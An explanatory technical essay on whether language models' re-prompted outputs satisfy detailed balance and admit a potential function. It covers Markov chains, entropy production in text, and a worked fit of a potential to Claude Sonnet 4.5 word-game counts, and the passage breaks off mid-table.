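# Can a language model's outputs be described by a potential function, and what would a fitted one show?

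## What does it mean to say that a model's outputs follow a potential?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, drawing each next piece at random from probabilities it computes. The same request can therefore produce different answers, and researchers can study the answers as they would any random process, by counting how often one thing follows another. Physicists can describe some random processes simply, by assigning a number, called a potential, to each state the system can be in. The system tends to move from states with high potential to states with low potential, and the difference between two states' potentials determines how much more likely it is to move from the higher to the lower than the reverse. In December 2025, a group of physicists proposed that the outputs of language models fit this kind of description.

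*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on a word game. The model receives a word whose letters add up to 100, counting from A = 1 to Z = 26, and has to give another such word. Given WIZARDS (23+9+26+1+18+4+19), it might answer BUZZY (2+21+26+26+25). It then receives BUZZY with the same instructions. After thousands of rounds, patterns appear in its answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from BUZZY to ATTITUDE 2,055 times, but never went from ATTITUDE to BUZZY in roughly 3,500 attempts.

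An imbalance between these two words is not enough to show that ATTITUDE has a lower potential than BUZZY, or that the model is moving toward lower potential.

### States, transitions and the long run

Each word in the game is a state, meaning one complete item that the model receives or produces. The transition probability T(g←f) is the chance that the model produces state g when given state f. If the next state depends only on the current one, the sequence of states is a Markov chain.

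The word game is a Markov chain by construction. The prompt holds only the fixed instructions and the current word, so earlier words cannot influence the next one. They could if the prompt held the whole conversation. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) is about animals, not language models, but its approach of defining the state more richly when the past matters also applies here. For a language model, the state could be the whole transcript. However, a growing transcript never recurs, so there would be no returns to a state to count.

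Now let the game run for a very long time and record the share of turns that each word takes up. Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the chain can get from any one of them to any other, perhaps by way of several more. Then the shares settle down to values that do not depend on the starting word. These values are the stationary distribution, π, and they satisfy

π(g) = Σ_f T(g←f) π(f) for every state g.

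The sum on the right is the total probability of being at g after one step, including the probability of having started at g and stayed there. In the long run, the probability of entering each state equals the probability of leaving it.

### Detailed balance

Stationarity constrains each state as a whole. Detailed balance is a stronger condition that constrains each pair of states:

π(f) T(g←f) = π(g) T(f←g) for every pair f, g.

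The left side is the share of all steps that go from f to g, and the right side is the share that go from g to f. In a group of towns joined by roads, every town's population can hold steady even when everybody drives clockwise, because as many people drive into each town as drive out. Under detailed balance, each road carries equal traffic in both directions, so there is no net clockwise flow.

Detailed balance is a much stronger condition than stationarity, as the University of Chicago's *STAT253/317 Lecture 6 Time Reversibility (§4.8)* shows by counting equations. Each state has one unknown share. Stationarity gives one equation per state, while detailed balance gives one per pair of states, and with more than three states there are more pairs than unknowns. Every finite chain has a stationary distribution, but most have no distribution that satisfies detailed balance.

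A chain that satisfies detailed balance is called reversible. Vastola and Rajan imagine a film of an animal's behaviour played backwards. If detailed balance holds and the chain has settled into its long-run shares, a viewer can't tell which way the film is running, because every transition is as likely to appear as its reverse.

### From detailed balance to a potential

A potential is a number V(f) for each state such that

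ln[T(g←f) / T(f←g)] = V(f) − V(g).

If V(f) is higher than V(g) by 1, the step from f to g is about 2.72 times as probable as the step back. V is measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Song and colleagues multiply V by a factor β, called the inverse temperature in physics, but it only sets the scale, so the formula here absorbs it into V. Only differences in V matter, because adding the same constant to every V leaves these ratios unchanged.

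Detailed balance and the existence of such a V are equivalent. If detailed balance holds, then T(g←f)/T(f←g) = π(g)/π(f), and taking logarithms and setting V = −ln π gives the definition of a potential. Conversely, if some V satisfies the definition, then e^(−V(f)) T(g←f) = e^(−V(g)) T(f←g) for every pair, which is detailed balance with e^(−V) in place of π. Summing over f shows that e^(−V), rescaled to add up to 1, is stationary. A chain that can reach every state from every other has only one stationary distribution, so this must be π, and V must equal −ln π up to a constant. A low potential therefore means that the chain visits the state often.

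There is a way to check for a potential without knowing π. Heights on a map have the property that a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as much as they have descended. Differences in V must behave in the same way, so the logarithms above must add up to zero round any closed path. For three states this amounts to

T(B←A) T(C←B) T(A←C) = T(C←A) T(B←C) T(A←B).

This is the loop condition, or Kolmogorov's criterion: the product of transition probabilities around any closed path is the same in both directions. The University of Chicago lecture proves that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, provided that every possible step can be reversed. It is sufficient because we can give one state a height of 0 and find the height of any other state by adding up the logarithms of the ratios of forward to reverse probabilities along a path to it. The loop condition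 ensures that every path gives the same height.

It follows that a chain without loops always has a potential, as long as each step can go both ways. Two states alone always have one. So do states strung out in a line, each connected only to its neighbours. A measured imbalance between BUZZY and ATTITUDE can never count for or against the claim by itself, since some pair of numbers will always fit it. (A reverse step with probability exactly zero would rule out a finite potential, but a count of zero cannot separate the impossible from the very rare.)

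### Two chains with three states

For example, a chain with states A, B and C might spend 50% of its time in A, 30% in B and 20% in C. It moves between states with the following probabilities and otherwise stays where it is.

| Step | Probability | Probability of the reverse step | Flow in each direction | ln of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.51 |
| A to C | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.92 |
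| B to C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.41 |

The flow between each pair of states is the same in both directions, so detailed balance holds. The transition probabilities around the loop from A to B to C and back to A multiply to 0.12 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0024, and those in the reverse direction multiply to 0.08 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.0024. The potential is V(A) = 0.69, V(B) = 1.20 and V(C) = 1.61, and the differences between these values match the last column.

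A process that has no net flow once it settles can still drift before then. The average value of V falls from 1.61 to 1.03 if this chain starts at C, at the top, and rises from 0.69 to 1.03 if it starts at A, at the bottom. Once the chain has settled, steps up and steps down are equally common. Song and colleagues compare this to molecules, which can have a net flow from one place to another even though each microscopic motion is reversible. So outputs drift towards low potential only if the chain starts high, and the drift stops once the chain settles.

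The second chain tends to cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Each step in that direction has probability 0.3 and each reverse step has probability 0.1, so every forward step is three times as likely as its reverse, a stronger imbalance than any in the table. If a potential existed, B would be below A by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. C would be below B by the same amount, and A below C, which would put A 3.30 nats below itself. This is impossible, so the chain has no potential. The loop products also differ, at 0.027 in the forward direction and 0.001 in reverse.

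The circulating chain still has a stationary distribution. Each state loses 0.4 of its share at every step and receives as much from its two neighbours, so π is one third everywhere. Unlike a reversible chain, it has a steady current round the ring. Physicists measure this current by entropy production, which is how distinguishable a process is from its own reversal. For such a ring, Vastola and Rajan give the formula (forward rate − reverse rate) × log(forward rate / reverse rate). This is 0.2 × ln 3, or about 0.22 nats per step, for the circulating chain and zero for the chain in the table.

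Calvert and Randall (2025), in *Local–global correlations of dynamics on disordered energy landscapes*, use a general formula that covers both examples. They write the rate of moving from i to j as exp(W_i − B_ij + F_ij). W_i belongs to the state alone. B_ij is a barrier between two states, the same in both directions. F_ij is a driving force, which changes sign when the direction is reversed. In the ratio of a step to its reverse, the barrier cancels:

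ln(rate from i to j / rate from j to i) = W_i − W_j + 2F_ij.

With no forces, W is the potential, as in the chain in the table. In the circulating chain, all the values of W are equal and a force of ½ ln 3 pushes round the ring. Because the barrier cancels, a potential does not determine the speed of a process. If every probability in the table were halved, the chain would move half as often, but V would be the same.

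### Four things that "has a potential" can mean

The phrase covers at least four different claims, and an argument that establishes one of them can easily pass for an argument for another.

The weakest meaning is that the chain has a stationary distribution π, so one can compute −ln π and call it a potential. This is possible for any finite chain that can reach every state from every other. Calvert and Randall report that −ln π is called an "effective potential" even where detailed balance fails. But −ln π alone does not describe how the chain moves. *Quantifying the potential and flux landscapes for nonequilibrium multiverse* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2019), a cosmology paper, defines a potential this way for a system without detailed balance, and recovering the dynamics then also requires the circulating flux. The paper's method splits each forward probability of 0.3 in the circulating chain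 into a balanced part of 0.2 and a flux part of 0.1. A chain that moved with probability 0.2 in every direction would have the same π and no circulation. The *detailed balance* entry in nLab, an online mathematics reference, gives an extreme case in which four states follow one another in a fixed cycle, always in the same direction, and π is again uniform.

Another claim is that some V fits the transitions best. Minimising a chosen measure of mismatch produces a V, much as linear regression produces a straight line even when the data are not linear. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their fitting procedure, applied to a chain in general, merely finds "the most ordered arrangement" of the states. Applied to the circulating chain, it gives every state the same value, which agrees exactly with −ln π because that is also flat. Song and colleagues report that their fitted potential for one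 model correlates at 0.97 with −ln π (after averaging within bins). This is reassuring about the computation, but it cannot show that detailed balance holds. They do not use −ln π as a test because, they say, doing so would assume what the test is meant to establish.

The third claim, which sounds the most like rolling downhill, is that V never rises at any step. Mathematicians call such a V a Lyapunov function. This condition is close to incompatible with detailed balance, rather than a stricter version of it. Under detailed balance, a chain that can go from f to g can also go back, so a V that never rises must be the same at f and g, and therefore across every set of connected states. The reversible chain above, however, moves from A to B, where V is higher, on 12% of its turns at A. A chain that always descends takes steps it cannot reverse, and the University of Chicago lecture shows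 that no such chain can be reversible.

Detailed balance is a strong claim because it requires a single set of potential values, one for each state, to account for the imbalance between forward and backward transition probabilities for every pair of states. One loop of states refutes it if the product of the transition probabilities around the loop differs between the two directions.

This is the claim that Zhuo-Yang Song, Qing-Hong Cao, Ming-xing Luo and Hua Xing Zhu, of Peking University and the Beijing Computational Science Research Center, made for language models. They called it "a macroscopic physical law in LLM generative dynamics", though the revised paper also describes it, more cautiously, as an empirical tendency. If it holds even roughly, far fewer numbers are needed to describe a model's transitions. One of their models produced 645 valid words, which make 207,690 possible pairs,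 and 644 differences in potential would fix the imbalance of every pair. The claim also matters in practice, because systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve computer programs by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it, and people who run such a loop want to know where it is heading and when it will get stuck. Song and colleagues go further and infer that models have implicitly learned a potential instead of sets of rules and strategies. Detailed balance would not establish that by itself, because it is a property of the transition probabilities, however they arise, and a lookup table filled in with the numbers for A, B and C has it too.

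## At which level of text could a potential exist: tokens, sentences or whole answers?

Whether a potential exists depends on what counts as a state. Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Song and colleagues make their claim only about whole answers. It could not be true of tokens, whatever a model has learned.

### Tokens

A model's context is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one of those tokens, adds it to the end of the context and repeats. If the state is the whole context, each step leads to a state one token longer, so "each state is never visited more than once", as Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) put it in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*.

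A model that writes by appending can turn "The cat" into "The cat sat" but can never go back. Because every reverse step is impossible, no finite potential can exist. The process does have a Lyapunov function, since minus the length of the text falls at every step. But every model that writes by appending has this same function, so it gives no information about any particular model.

Real models can read only a limited number of tokens, called the context window, so states can recur. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat every sequence that fits in the window as a state. Each step adds a token to the end. Once the window is full, each step also deletes the first token, so the chain never returns to a shorter sequence. Zekri and colleagues prove that this chain has a unique stationary distribution.

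Most of the chain's steps still have no reverse. Suppose the window holds the tokens *abc* and slides along to *bcd*. Every window that can follow *bcd* begins with *cd*, so the chain can return to *abc* in one step only if *c* is the same token as *a* and *d* is the same as *b*, which means the text alternates between two tokens. Zekri and colleagues use a toy model that writes only 0s and 1s and has a window of three. It has eight full windows and 16 possible steps between them. Two steps leave the window unchanged (000 and 111), two connect 010 and 101 in both directions, and the other twelve go one way only. With a realistic vocabulary and window, two-way steps are a tiny fraction of the total.

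Text generated with a fixed window therefore flows in cycles. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) studies n-gram models, which predict the next token from a fixed number of preceding ones, to find which distributions of text stay the same when such a model is repeatedly fitted to its own output. Each of these distributions is a mixture of flows around directed cycles. For sequences of three tokens in an alphabet of two, there are six basic cycles. Three are reversible because they repeat one token or alternate between two. The other three, which repeat 001, 011 and 0011, run through their windows in a fixed order, and no opposite flow exists to cancel them. Riis does not claim that modern models are n-gram models, but they share the sliding window that causes the one-way flow.

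### An energy for every text

If the states are complete texts, by contrast, any language model that gives every text a positive probability has an energy function. An energy-based model assigns an energy E to each text and gives the text a probability proportional to e^(−E), so texts with lower energy are more likely. Setting E = −ln p(text) puts the language model in this form.

This energy always exists, as −ln π does for an arbitrary chain. It ranks texts by how likely the model is to write them, but doesn't describe how often one text leads to another. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) uses the word "potential" in a different sense, for e^(−U), where U is the energy of a whole text. This potential doesn't describe transitions either, and it is high for likely texts, whereas V is low for states that a chain visits often.

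Blondel and colleagues go beyond this relabelling by proving that the scores an autoregressive language model gives to next tokens can be translated exactly into an energy for the whole response, and back. Language models are autoregressive because they build up the probability of a text from the probabilities of successive tokens. The energy is −R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the complete response.

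Converting energies to next-token scores is difficult because a good first token may lead to poor endings. Suppose a model can give only three responses, "A C", "A D" and "B C", all with the same energy. Each should then have probability ⅓. To achieve this one token at a time, the model must begin with A two thirds of the time, because two of the three responses begin with A. In the conversion, a token's score is its immediate reward plus the value of the context it leads to, which is the logarithm of the total weight of all possible continuations. Here A gets ln 2 and B gets ln 1 = 0, which gives the required odds of two to one.

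Blondel and colleagues take this as a reason to think that a model that predicts the next token can, in principle, plan ahead. The equivalence assumes that the functions are flexible enough to take any value for any context. Computing next-token scores from energies also takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the length of the response, although the reverse takes little computation. In their experiments, on synthetic models small enough to compute the sums exactly, the autoregressive and energy-based models reached the same minimum training loss. By contrast, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, says that an autoregressive model "gives the global energy up". The network does not compute that energy directly, but one can recover it from the next-token scores.

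The translation also produces an equation that is easy to confuse with the one for a potential. Write L(s) for the value of a context s, and s′ for the context after the next token. Then

ln(probability of going from s to s′) = immediate reward + L(s′) − L(s).

The right side contains a difference between two states' values, as in the definition of V. But the left side is the logarithm of the forward probability alone, not of its ratio to the reverse probability. The reverse probability is zero here.

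The equivalence doesn't help at the level of the word game either, because the energy depends on the prompt as well as the response. The prompts containing BUZZY and ATTITUDE each have their own list of energies for possible answers, whereas a potential would have to be a single list that serves for every prompt. The circulating three-state chain has a list of energies for each state but no potential. From A it moves to B with probability 0.3, moves to C with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.6, which corresponds to energies of 1.20, 2.30 and 0.51. B and C have similar lists, and each of the three lists is a valid energy-based model.

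### Sentences in reverse order

Sliding windows make a text look more irreversible than it is. The endless sequence 001001001… reads the same in both directions, but its two-token windows always cycle in the order 00, 01, 10. A fairer comparison is to reverse the text itself and measure how probable the result is.

Sagawa (2026) does this in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*. The method computes the probability of a text under a model, puts its tokens in the opposite order, and computes the probability of the reversed text under the same model. The entropy production of that one text is

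σ = ln p(text) − ln p(reversed text).

If energy is −ln p, this quantity is the energy of the reversed text minus the energy of the original. Its average over texts drawn from the model cannot be negative. For a Markov chain, it reduces to the usual entropy production, apart from a term that depends on the two ends of the sequence. The calculation also works without the Markov property, because the model supplies the probability of each token given everything before it.

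Sagawa's example starts from the statement "If I don't study, then my mom will get angry." The backward process puts the mother's anger first and gives the probability that no studying follows, which is low. This is different from inferring what came before, since someone who sees an angry mother can infer with some confidence that there was no studying. The sequence is irreversible because its forward probability is much higher than its backward probability.

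Sagawa tested the method on about 500 texts of 120 tokens each, generated by GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With the tokens reversed, entropy production was far above zero for the typical text, mostly because reversal breaks the syntax. "This is a book" becomes "book a is This", to which any model of English assigns a very low probability, whatever the text is about.

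To exclude the effect of grammar, Sagawa reversed the order of the sentences but kept the words within each sentence in order. The entropy production per token was much smaller, but its average was still positive. This method requires texts that end at a full stop. Shortening the texts to meet this requirement hardly changed the average for token-by-token reversal, so the drop comes from reversing larger units. Reversing blocks of a fixed number of tokens gave higher values than reversing groups of sentences of similar size, presumably because fixed blocks split sentences.

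The positive average shows that GPT-2 on average assigns a higher probability to its sentences in their original order than in reverse, but it does not show a steady circulation. In Sagawa's one-variable mathematical example, entropy production stops growing as the sequence gets longer, because it comes entirely from how the sequence starts, while in a two-variable example it keeps growing in proportion to length. The GPT-2 samples contained only about five sentences each, and opening sentences differ from later ones (they rarely begin with "He" or "However"). Some of the sentence-level effect could therefore come from the beginning and end of the text.

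Sagawa then tested whether the measure responds to the order of events. Five language models each wrote 100 causal and 100 non-causal texts of four sentences. In a causal text, for example, a glass slips from Alice's hand, falls, breaks and leaves a wet stain. In a non-causal text, a library lends an atlas, hosts a chess tournament, displays photographs and receives a shelf. Every sentence in a text begins with the same noun phrase, and the prompt bans pronouns and connectives because they would reveal the order.

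GPT-2 then scored each text in both orders, and Sagawa repeated the analysis with Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about 30 times larger. The table gives rank correlations. Each compares every causal text with every non-causal text, and equals the share of pairs in which the causal text has the higher entropy production minus the share in which the non-causal text does. A value of +0.46 means the causal text is higher in 73% of pairs. Asterisks mark differences with p below 0.05.

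| Model that wrote the texts | Tokens reversed, GPT-2 | Sentences reversed, GPT-2 | Tokens reversed, Qwen3 | Sentences reversed, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.34* | +0.46* | −0.34* | +0.57* |
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.20* | +0.27* | −0.32* | +0.38* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.10 | +0.26* | +0.19* | +0.44* |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.35* |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | −0.46* | +0.09 | −0.24* | +0.16* |

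Reversing the tokens gives a result whose sign depends on which model wrote the texts. Reversing the sentences gives a positive difference in all ten comparisons. With the larger model, this difference is significant for all five sets of texts, though only just for GPT-5.6 Pro (p = 0.045, uncorrected for multiple tests). So sentence order has a direction that grammar does not explain.

It is less clear what produces that direction. The labels "causal" and "non-causal" come from the prompt rather than a formal criterion, and the two sets may also differ in style. The causal texts also describe events in the order they happened, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of causation from that of chronological order. The significance tests assume that the texts within each set are independent, but they may not be, because a model wrote each set in a single response.

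This means we should not expect a model's text to look reversible as it unfolds, even when every sentence stays intact. It does not test whether a potential exists, because each sentence depends on everything before it, so successive sentences do not form a Markov chain, and the same sentence seldom recurs.

### Whole answers

Re-prompting makes two-way steps between answers possible because each turn starts with a fresh context, so the reverse of a step is another forward run of the model from a different starting point. In the word game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went back and forth between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. Each time, it received one word in a new prompt and generated the other from left to right, without having to undo any tokens.

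The transition probability between answers is therefore a sum,

T(g←f) = Σ p(token sequence | prompt containing f),

over all token sequences that the surrounding program reads as the answer g. A model that reasons before it answers can reach the same word by an enormous number of routes, and all of them count towards the same transition. Physicists call this merging of detailed configurations coarse-graining. Song and colleagues describe their state space as "coarse-grained compared to the complete generation sequence", and it is at this level that they propose detailed balance.

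Song and colleagues define a state as all the information that the agent (the model together with the program that prompts it) keeps from one step to the next. In the word game, this is one word. In practical systems, it may include task objectives, summaries of earlier work, code and files. They argue that the rest of the history can be left out because such systems routinely run far beyond the context window and have to summarize what they have done before they continue.

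This is a good reason to think that the distilled record is a Markov state, but the answer alone may not be one. If an agent passes on an answer together with notes about what it has already tried, the state is the answer plus the notes. Counting only answers merges states that have the same answer but different notes, even though the next step may depend on those notes.

### What merging can hide

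If detailed balance holds in the long run among individual states, merging them into groups preserves it. The traffic from one group to another is the sum of the traffic between their members, so if the traffic between each pair of members is equal in both directions, the total is too. More generally, Sagawa shows that the entropy production of a full Markov process is at least as large as that of any partial observation of it. A long-run net flow around a loop of answers would therefore be evidence that the underlying process is irreversible, but merging can hide such flows, so their absence would not be evidence that it is reversible.

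The circulating chain is the simplest example of this. If we merge B and C into one state, the ring becomes a two-state chain, and once a two-state chain has settled, the flow between its states is always equal in both directions. Flow still enters the merged state mostly through B and leaves mostly through C, but we can no longer see this because B and C are recorded as the same state.

*Principles of bursty mRNA expression and irreversibility in single cells* (Holehouse, 2024) models a more realistic case, gene expression, in which cells copy genes into molecules called mRNA. In the model, a gene switches at random between an "on" state, in which it produces mRNA quickly, and an "off" state, in which it produces little. The mRNA molecules leave the cell's nucleus one by one. A full description of the system gives the state of the gene and the number of mRNA molecules in the nucleus. This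 description has a steady net flow, because the number of molecules tends to climb while the gene is on and fall while it is off.

Most experiments can measure the number of mRNA molecules but not whether the gene is on or off. Holehouse shows that the counts alone satisfy detailed balance exactly, because the upward flow with the gene on cancels the downward flow with it off. The flows must cancel because the count changes by one at a time, and there can be no circulation among states arranged in a line. Recording only the gene's state also hides the circulation, since that leaves just two states.

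The hidden irreversibility can be large. Holehouse derives the formula

entropy production rate = (ρ_on − ρ_off) σ_on σ_off ln(ρ_on/ρ_off) / [(σ_on + σ_off)(e + σ_on + σ_off)],

where ρ_on and ρ_off are the rates of mRNA production in the two states, σ_on and σ_off are the rates at which the gene switches on and off, and e (here a rate, not the base of natural logarithms) is the rate at which each molecule leaves. With production rates of 30 and ⅓, switching rates of ½ and a leaving rate of 1, this comes to about 16.7 nats per unit of time. As ρ_off approaches zero it grows without limit, because the system can then no longer add a molecule with the gene off, which would be the reverse of losing one. The counts still balance perfectly. Holehouse calls this "detailed balance without equilibrium".

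The merged ring and the mRNA counts have also lost the Markov property. In the ring, the chain returns to A with probability 0.1 from B and 0.3 from C, so the merged state returns to A with probability 0.2 on average. But if the chain has only just left A, it is three times as likely to be at B as at C, and the probability is only 0.15. The next step therefore depends on how long ago the chain was at A, as well as on the current merged state. Similarly, a recent burst of new mRNA suggests that the gene is on and that more is coming. Merging is guaranteed to preserve the Markov property from any starting point only if every member of a group has the same total probability of moving into each of the other groups.

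This condition is easy to violate in language because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Sagawa suggests that an analysis at the level of meaning may have to merge paraphrases. If a researcher counts paraphrases as the same answer but still passes the exact wording to the model, the next answer may depend on differences in wording that were merged in the count. The word game avoids this problem because only the word itself carries over to the next step.

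A merged process can be exactly Markov and still hide a circulation, so checking for memory will not always reveal one. Suppose each answer in the reversible chain with states A, B and C also comes in three phrasings. The phrasing moves around a ring independently of the answer, with probability 0.3 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Someone who records only the answers sees a Markov chain with a perfect potential, but the full process produces 0.22 nats of entropy per step.

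Even in the word game, the model generates the tokens of each answer in one direction only. This resembles Holehouse's limiting case, in which the detailed process is completely irreversible but the counts still balance. If answers satisfy detailed balance, the potential describes the loop formed by the prompt, the model and the program that reads its output, observed once per turn. The process that generates each answer need not satisfy detailed balance.

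## How is a potential estimated from counts of transitions?

Researchers have to estimate a language model's potential indirectly. They show the model the same answers many times, count the answers it gives in return, turn the counts into transition probabilities, and look for the values of the potential V that best fit those probabilities. Song and colleagues set out a procedure for this. The steps after sampling are arithmetic on a table of counts and don't use the model.

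### From prompts to transition probabilities

The first step is to choose the states and a prompt. A program has to identify which state, if any, an output is, so the states need a rule like the one about letters adding up to 100. The prompt has to stay fixed, because different instructions could produce different transition probabilities. It also helps if the model's outputs follow the rule. Song and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 starting words each, with ten attempts per word, and found that more capable models gave a larger share of valid answers. They used some of the best performers in their experiments.

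The program then shows the model a state, records the answer, and repeats. In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of six words was the prompt between 2,435 and 3,595 times. With GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, nearly every answer also became a prompt, which gave 19,968 transitions among 645 words. A third dataset, with 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas, comes from IdeaSearchFitter, a program that asks language models for formulas to fit a set of measurements. Song and colleagues set the program to pick the next formula to show almost uniformly at random.

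Researchers can choose how often to prompt the model with each state, because a transition probability describes only what happens after the model is given that state. *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (Trendelkamp-Schroer, Wu and colleagues, 2015) relies on the same freedom to combine simulations of molecules that started from different configurations. The simulations need not have run long enough for the share of time spent in each configuration to settle.

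Write N(g←f) for the number of times the model answered g when shown f, and N₀(f) for the number of times it saw f. The estimate is

T(g←f) ≈ N(g←f) / N₀(f).

These counts can be small. GPT-5 Nano answered each word about 31 times on average, and each distinct transition occurred only about twice.

### The action

Song and colleagues choose V to minimise a quantity they call the action:

S = Σ T(g←f) exp[−(V(f) − V(g))/2],

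where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different states. Each transition contributes its probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on whether V falls or rises. A fall of 2 nats multiplies the contribution by 0.37, and a rise of 2 nats multiplies it by 2.72. The action is therefore small when common transitions go down and only rare ones go up.

The name comes from the principle of least action in physics, where the action is a total along a path through time. Here, S does not involve a path and serves as a loss function, a measure of mismatch to be minimized in fitting.

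The action is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, because each term is an exponential of a difference between two values of V and the terms are added with positive weights. Any point where its slope is zero in every direction is therefore a global minimum, so a search cannot get stuck at a higher local minimum.

To find that point, take the derivative of S with respect to V(f) for one state f. Transitions out of f contribute with a minus sign and transitions into f with a plus sign. Setting the total to zero gives the balance condition

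Σ_g T(g←f) exp[−(V(f) − V(g))/2] = Σ_g T(f←g) exp[−(V(g) − V(f))/2].

The left side is the reweighted flow out of f, written out(f), and the right side is the reweighted flow into f, written in(f). At the minimum, the two are equal for every state.

If the chain satisfies detailed balance, its potential solves these equations by making the two terms for each pair of states equal. Substituting ln[T(g←f)/T(f←g)] for V(f) − V(g) turns both the term for f to g and the term for g to f into √[T(g←f) T(f←g)]. The exponent contains a factor of one half so that these terms match. Without it, the minimum would fall at potential differences half as large.

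A chain can meet the balance condition without having a potential. The circulating three-state chain has none, but it meets the condition when every V is the same, because each state then has an outflow and an inflow of 0.4. Like stationarity, the condition constrains only the totals for each state.

### Matrix balancing

Numerical analysts have been solving this problem since 1960 to make computing the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that summarise how it acts) less prone to rounding errors. Before the computation, software rescales the matrix so that each row has the same total as the corresponding column, multiplying row i by a positive number and dividing column i by the same number.

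Cai, Altschuler and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Near-Linear Runtime for a Classical Matrix Preconditioning Algorithm*, write the problem as minimising Σ A_ij exp(u_i − u_j) over the numbers u_i. This sum is exactly the action if A_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j and u = −V/2. Row totals are then outflows and column totals are inflows.

The standard method is E. E. Osborne's algorithm. It visits the states in turn and replaces

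V(f) with V(f) + ln[out(f)/in(f)].

If more flows out of f than in, the algorithm raises V(f), which weakens the outflow and strengthens the inflow until both equal √[out(f) in(f)]. This update lowers the action by (√out(f) − √in(f))². It usually unbalances other states, so the algorithm cycles through the states until the remaining imbalances are negligible.

This can work quickly, as it does for the reversible chain with states A, B and C. With every V at zero, the outflow from A is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 and the inflow is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, so the first update sets V(A) to ln 0.5, or −0.69.

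| Stage | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8500 |
| After updating A | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.8157 |
| After updating B | −0.69 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.8102 |
| After updating C | −0.69 | −0.28 | 0.17 | 0.8083 |
| After a second round | −0.77 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.8078 |

After two rounds B lies 0.52 above A and C lies 0.92 above A. The exact differences are 0.51 and 0.92.

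Python, MATLAB and other packages use Osborne's algorithm by default, but for nearly 60 years nobody had a bound on its running time, according to *Near-linear convergence of the Random Osborne algorithm for Matrix Balancing* (2020). The paper proves that, for a given accuracy, the work grows almost in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the matrix. The matrix for GPT-5 Nano's 645 words has 9,473 non-zero entries, so fitting the potential takes very little computation compared with calling the model.

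A finite solution exists only if every state can be reached from every other, directly or through other states. If the data contain steps out of a state but none into it, raising its V always lowers the action, so V goes to infinity, and if there are steps in but none out, V goes to minus infinity. In the GPT-5 Nano data, 630 of the 645 words can all reach one another. The other 15 appeared as answers but never as prompts, so a fit has to leave them out. A program that stops after a fixed number of iterations will return a large finite number in place of an infinite value, so it helps to check which states are connected before fitting.

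### Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked through

The counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are simple enough to fit by hand. Each row gives the word in the prompt.

| Prompt | ATTITUDE | PERSONAL | PROBLEM | DISCIPLINE | TURKEY | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTITUDE | – | 31 | 27 | 4 | 0 | 3,480 | 3,542 |
| PERSONAL | 3,500 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| PROBLEM | 3,401 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,401 |
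| DISCIPLINE | 2,435 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 2,435 |
| TURKEY | 3,521 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 74 | 3,595 |
| BUZZY | 2,055 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,254 | 218 | 3,527 |

There is no column for BUZZY because the model never produced it from another word. A failure is either a word whose letters do not add up to 100 or a repetition of the word in the prompt. Song and colleagues report that repetitions were especially common after ATTITUDE.

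We set V(ATTITUDE) to zero. PERSONAL has transitions only to and from ATTITUDE, so its balance condition involves only that pair. The model went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE every time and from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL 31 times in 3,542, which gives V(PERSONAL) = ln(3,542/31) = 4.74. The same calculation gives V(PROBLEM) = ln(3,542/27) = 4.88 and V(DISCIPLINE) = ln(3,542/4) = 6.79.

Song and colleagues report 4.7, 4.8 and 6.4. The 6.4 does not follow from their counts, because it would require about six moves from ATTITUDE to DISCIPLINE and they counted four.

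BUZZY has steps out and none in, so its fitted value is infinite. TURKEY is less obvious, because the model did reach it 1,254 times, always from BUZZY. Suppose we hold V(BUZZY) at some finite value b. The balance condition for TURKEY is then

0.979 exp[−V(TURKEY)/2] = 0.356 exp[−(b − V(TURKEY))/2],

and its solution is V(TURKEY) = b/2 + 1.01. As b goes to infinity, TURKEY follows at half the pace. In terms of the chain, the only way into TURKEY is from a word that the chain never revisits, so in the long run it never visits TURKEY either.

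The four words with finite values form a star with ATTITUDE in the middle. A star has no loops, so some potential would have fitted any counts.

### Failures and repetitions

ATTITUDE has a far lower potential than the other words mainly because the model almost always failed to give a valid new word after it. If we leave these failures out of the denominator, 62 transitions from ATTITUDE remain, and the probability of moving to PERSONAL rises from 31/3,542 to 31/62. PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE had no failures, so their probabilities of moving to ATTITUDE stay at 1.

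| Word | V, failures counted | V, failures left out |
|---|---|---|
| ATTITUDE | 0 | 0 |
| PERSONAL | 4.74 | 0.69 |
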